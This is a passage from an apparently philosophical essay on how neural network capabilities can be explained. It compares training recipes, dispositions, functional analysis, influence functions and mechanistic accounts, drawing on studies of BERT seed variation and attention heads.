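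Explaining the model's answer of 57 by its ability to add excludes other explanations and predicts further answers. If the model was adding, it should answer 58 to 24 + 34, and if it was obeying the instruction, it should answer 57 again. So the explanation isn't empty, though it can sound like that of the doctor in Molière, who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The explanation doesn't describe how the model adds.

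Applying the definition also leads to a different conclusion from searching for traces. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, and treat prompts as background conditions. An unlearned model that still reveals someone's email address when the prompt is unusual enough therefore still has the capability. If it reveals the address only after further training, it had lost the capability, because further training makes a different model. Boglioni and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model that has lost a capability in this sense can still contain much of what it learned.

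Harding and Sharadin concede that their test cannot distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour. It also relies on changing the input in ways that shouldn't matter, and for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change matters. They accept that deciding whether a model is really doing X may therefore require looking inside it and changing its representations.

This concession supports claim 6 less than it may seem to, because claim 6 concerns only what an explanation must mention. A detective may need fingerprints to find out that the gardener stole the silver, but can explain the theft by the gardener's debt without mentioning fingerprints. Likewise, researchers may need evidence from inside a network to establish that it is adding, but the explanation "it is adding" doesn't mention any place in the network.

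### Sub-tasks and the demand for parts

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins described functional analysis, which explains a complicated capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones. On an assembly line, for example, each worker does something simple, and the order of the steps explains how the factory makes a car. We could break down naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas into finding the state and then its capital. If this analysis is right, a model that puts a city in the wrong state should name that state's capital, and anyone can test this without looking inside the model.

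Some philosophers of science, known as the new mechanists, think this is only the beginning of an explanation, and that a full one has to be mechanistic. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* summarises their view, which Carl Craver helped to develop, and applies it to networks. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two strategies for discovering a mechanism. Decomposition divides the system into parts or its behaviour into operations, and localisation assigns the operations to the parts.

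Rabiza's best example is an OpenAI study of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Cammarata and colleagues (2021) grouped the neurons in its first five convolutional layers into families and traced the connections between them. They found that early neurons respond to simple striped patterns, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and still later ones respond to full curves. Then they built these steps into a new network by hand. Rebuilding a mechanism is good evidence of understanding it, and they couldn't have worked out which weights to set from a list of sub-tasks alone.

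Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that functional analyses are incomplete sketches of mechanisms. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A functional analysis explains a capacity only if the system really performs the sub-tasks it lists.
2. A system performs a sub-task only if some of its parts, suitably organised, perform it.
3. So a functional analysis is correct only if there is a mechanism to match it.
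4. A complete explanation would therefore describe that mechanism.

The first three steps are convincing for networks. Two analyses can predict the same answers even when only one describes what the network does. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, had to change Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations to show that it used the step through Texas.

The fourth step shows only that a functional analysis leaves something out, and mechanistic explanations do too. Rabiza notes that mechanists stop at whatever level their discipline treats as unproblematic, and Cammarata and colleagues didn't describe the transistors that ran their network. Whether an omission matters depends on the question. An account of the two steps is enough to explain why a model gave the capital of the wrong state, but an engineer deciding which weights to change needs more.

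Daniel Weiskopf replied to the mechanists, also in 2011, that models in cognitive psychology can explain behaviour even if their components do not correspond to separate parts of the brain. On his view, such a model is explanatory because it captures real causal structure and shows how behaviour would differ in other circumstances. The two-weight network is a simple case of what he had in mind, since its two memories contribute separately to its answers but share both weights. A mechanist could answer that a direction in the weights is also a part, and Rabiza includes circuits and activation patterns among the possible parts of a network. But if a part can extend through the whole network, the demand for parts no longer supports claim 5.

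Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero argued in 2013 that some biological systems don't decompose even in this loose sense. Neuroscientists sometimes explain what a brain does by mathematical properties of its whole network of connections, such as how few steps separate any two regions, and no single region has such a property. Similarly, for artificial networks, Giorlandino and colleagues' capacity formula explains why a table of weights can hold only a limited number of random associations, and the explanation is the same wherever they are stored.

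Lillicrap and Kording are less hopeful about explanations at this level. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry effects of the animal's whole history. Both views are plausible, but for different questions. The capacity formula explains why a network runs out of room, but not why it lost Seattle and kept Paris.

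### Which examples made the difference

A fourth kind of explanation connects an answer directly to the training data. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted influence functions, a technique from statistics, to modern machine learning. An influence function estimates how a model's answer would change if one training example had been missing, without retraining the model:

$$\Delta f(x) \approx \nabla f(x)\cdot H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z)$$

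As in Domingos's equation, $\nabla f(x)$ shows how the answer to $x$ depends on each weight, and $\nabla \ell(z)$ does the same for the loss on training example $z$. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights change.

Suppose the one-weight model's examples are 1→3, 2→4 and 3→6. The best weight is 29/14, or about 2.07, so the model outputs 10.36 for the input 5. If the loss is half the squared error, $H$ is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and the slope of the loss on the outlier, 1→3, is −0.93. The estimated effect of leaving that example out is 5 × (−0.93)/14, or −0.33. Retraining without it gives a weight of 2 and an output of 10, a change of −0.36.

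An explanation of this kind resembles Russell's mnemic causation, because it links a past event to a present question without specifying anything in between. Russell had no way to calculate the link, but the influence function calculates it from the trained weights, which appear in every term. The influence function requires only the finished network and the data, whereas Domingos's equation requires a record of the whole course of training.

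The method can also miss causes. With the original examples, 1→2, 2→4 and 3→6, every example has an influence of zero, because the model fits each one exactly and the slope of its loss is zero. This is correct for each example alone, since removing any one of them still gives a weight of 2, but removing all three would leave the model untrained. Similarly, when a fact appears on thousands of web pages, removing any single page may not change whether a model answers "Seattle", although the pages together explain why it does.

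In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. For larger models, the most influential training texts shared less wording with the prompt and were more often about a similar idea. A text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the prompt and its completion. This is a useful regularity about how models learn facts, and describing it doesn't require identifying a layer or direction.

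In deep networks, however, the estimates often fail to match the results of actual retraining. Juhan Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that influence functions instead estimate how the network would change if it stayed close to its present weights. Retraining from new random weights can produce a very different network, even with the same examples.

### A hundred copies of BERT

The clearest demonstration is in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, for which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) further trained Google's language model BERT 100 times on the same task, judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights. Their training differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

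On new sentence pairs of the familiar kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, the copies scored from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%.

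The recipe explains why all the copies did equally well on familiar sentences. It also explains some shared failures. For example, no copy scored above 4% on pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". But the recipe cannot explain why one copy got two-thirds of the doctor-and-lawyer pairs right and another got none, because both had the same recipe.

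The random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, explains the difference in one sense. Changing the seed changes the outcome, so it meets Woodward's test for a cause. But this explanation doesn't help with new cases, because nobody can tell from a seed how a network will turn out without training it.

A description of what the copies do is more useful. Some copies treat shared words as enough to show that one sentence implies another, while others take more account of who did what to whom. This description names no place in the network, but it lets us predict how each copy will handle new sentences. It also raises the question of why some copies rely on shared words when all of them were trained almost identically.

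### Seeds in newer models

Later experiments found that the seed's effect depends on what researchers measure. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outliers. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion weights and different seeds averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 on a set of tests. But a special kind of early training appeared to change scores on a grammar test by anywhere from −0.3 to +0.9 points, depending on the seed.

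Further training can be less stable, even for a large model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. Changing the random seed affected its accuracy more than any change they tried to the data or method. The standard deviation across three runs was 4.4 percentage points, although with so few runs the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. The model reasoned entirely in Greek in all three runs, so the training recipe explains the language of the reasoning much better than it explains the accuracy.

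Random seeds can also determine whether a model acquires a skill. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) proposes that in smaller models capabilities compete for limited capacity, and that the starting weights and the order of the data influence which ones the model learns. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten seeds at each of the five Pythia sizes. Some skills appeared abruptly and at random during training, when the model learned the attention patterns that the task needs. This explains why one model has a skill and another lacks it by citing an internal difference, since only one has learned to attend to the right tokens.

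These models acquire a pattern of attention that need not always be in the same place. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked attention heads that attend to the token just before the current one. Such heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, across seeds and even across models, but their positions varied considerably from seed to seed. If ten networks share a skill but have the relevant head in different places, its position can't explain why they all have the skill, although someone who wanted to remove the head from one of them would need to know where it is.

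### A place or only a difference

Different seeds change nearly all the weights a little, and most of these changes don't affect the answer. An explanation has to identify one that does, and researchers have proposed several candidates for McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, mixed the weights of pairs of copies in varying proportions:

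$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, every weight is the average of the two copies' weights. Mixtures of two copies that did well on the unusual sentences worked well on ordinary ones, and so did mixtures of two copies that did badly. Mixtures of a good copy and a bad one had a higher loss on ordinary sentences than either copy alone, as if the copies lay in two valleys with a ridge between them. Which valley a copy was in predicted how it handled the unusual sentences.

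A ridge alone doesn't show that two networks behave differently. The model with weights $u$ and $v$ doubles its input whether they are 1 and 2 or −1 and −2, but averaging the two sets of weights gives a model that always outputs 0. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) note in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* that this kind of symmetry does not seem to separate networks fine-tuned from the same starting model, which makes the ridge between copies of BERT more informative.

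Juneja and colleagues' explanation is of some use in predicting whether more training would help a network. On a second task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, they found that further training made networks deep inside a valley more settled there, while some near the edge moved towards the other valley. But the explanation doesn't identify a place inside a network, because a valley is a region in the space of all possible weights.

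Brown and colleagues did roughly locate the difference between the copies. They built hybrids from the ten best and ten worst copies, with the early layers from one copy and the rest from another. Hybrids of two good copies or two bad copies lost almost no accuracy. Hybrids of a good and a bad copy lost a significant amount, but only when more than about three-quarters of the layers came from the first copy. They concluded that the copies differ mainly in their later layers. However, they tested the hybrids on ordinary sentences, so the result shows where the copies' activations stop being compatible, but not whether swapping the late layers would also swap their answers about the doctor and the lawyer.

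An internal difference can predict a network's behaviour without helping to produce it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets, varying the seed, the number of layers and other settings. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting. The string "())(" passes only the first. All the networks scored at least 99% on familiar strings, but they disagreed on strings like this one.

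Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguish points in a string where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from other points. Networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule, so the heads predicted how a network would treat new strings. When they forced all the heads to attend equally to everything, the rule weakened, as expected, in networks with one type of these heads, but strengthened in networks with another type. The second type had therefore been hindering the rule, even though its presence predicted that a network would follow it. Li and colleagues are content with prediction, but someone who wants to change the network's behaviour needs to know which type of head it has.

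The seed experiments therefore support a weaker requirement than the one in claim 6. An explanation of why two networks with the same training recipe differ has to mention something about the networks themselves, but this can be a strategy, an attention pattern or a region of weight space.

### Four questions, five kinds of explanation

The following table compares the four kinds of explanation, and the mechanists' kind, on the questions that people ask about a capability.

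| Explanation | Origin: how did the network acquire it? | Production: how does it get from input to output? | Contrast: why this case and not that one? | Change: what would make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | Yes, if it includes the data | No | Between recipes, but not between seeds | Different training |
| Disposition | No | No | Between doing the task and only seeming to | A different prompt |
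| Functional analysis | No | In outline | Between networks that use different sub-tasks | Anything that alters a sub-task |
| Training examples | Yes | No | Between networks with different data | Adding or removing examples |
| Mechanism | No | Yes | Between networks with the same recipe | Altering weights or activations |

Claim 6 is most plausible for the production question, because an account of how a network gets from an input to an output has to describe something that happens in between. It can do this as a series of steps without saying where in the network each step happens. The claim is least plausible for the origin question, because even a complete wiring diagram of the finished network may not show what it learned from, as with the identical one-weight models.

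People can sometimes answer the change question without knowing what distinguishes the networks. To make copies of BERT agree, McCoy and colleagues suggest using a design with stronger built-in tendencies, so that fewer solutions are equally attractive, or training the model on sentences that represent more of the language. Someone could test the second suggestion by adding many sentence pairs like the one about the doctor and the lawyer to the training data, training another 100 copies and counting how many still fail, without looking inside any of them.
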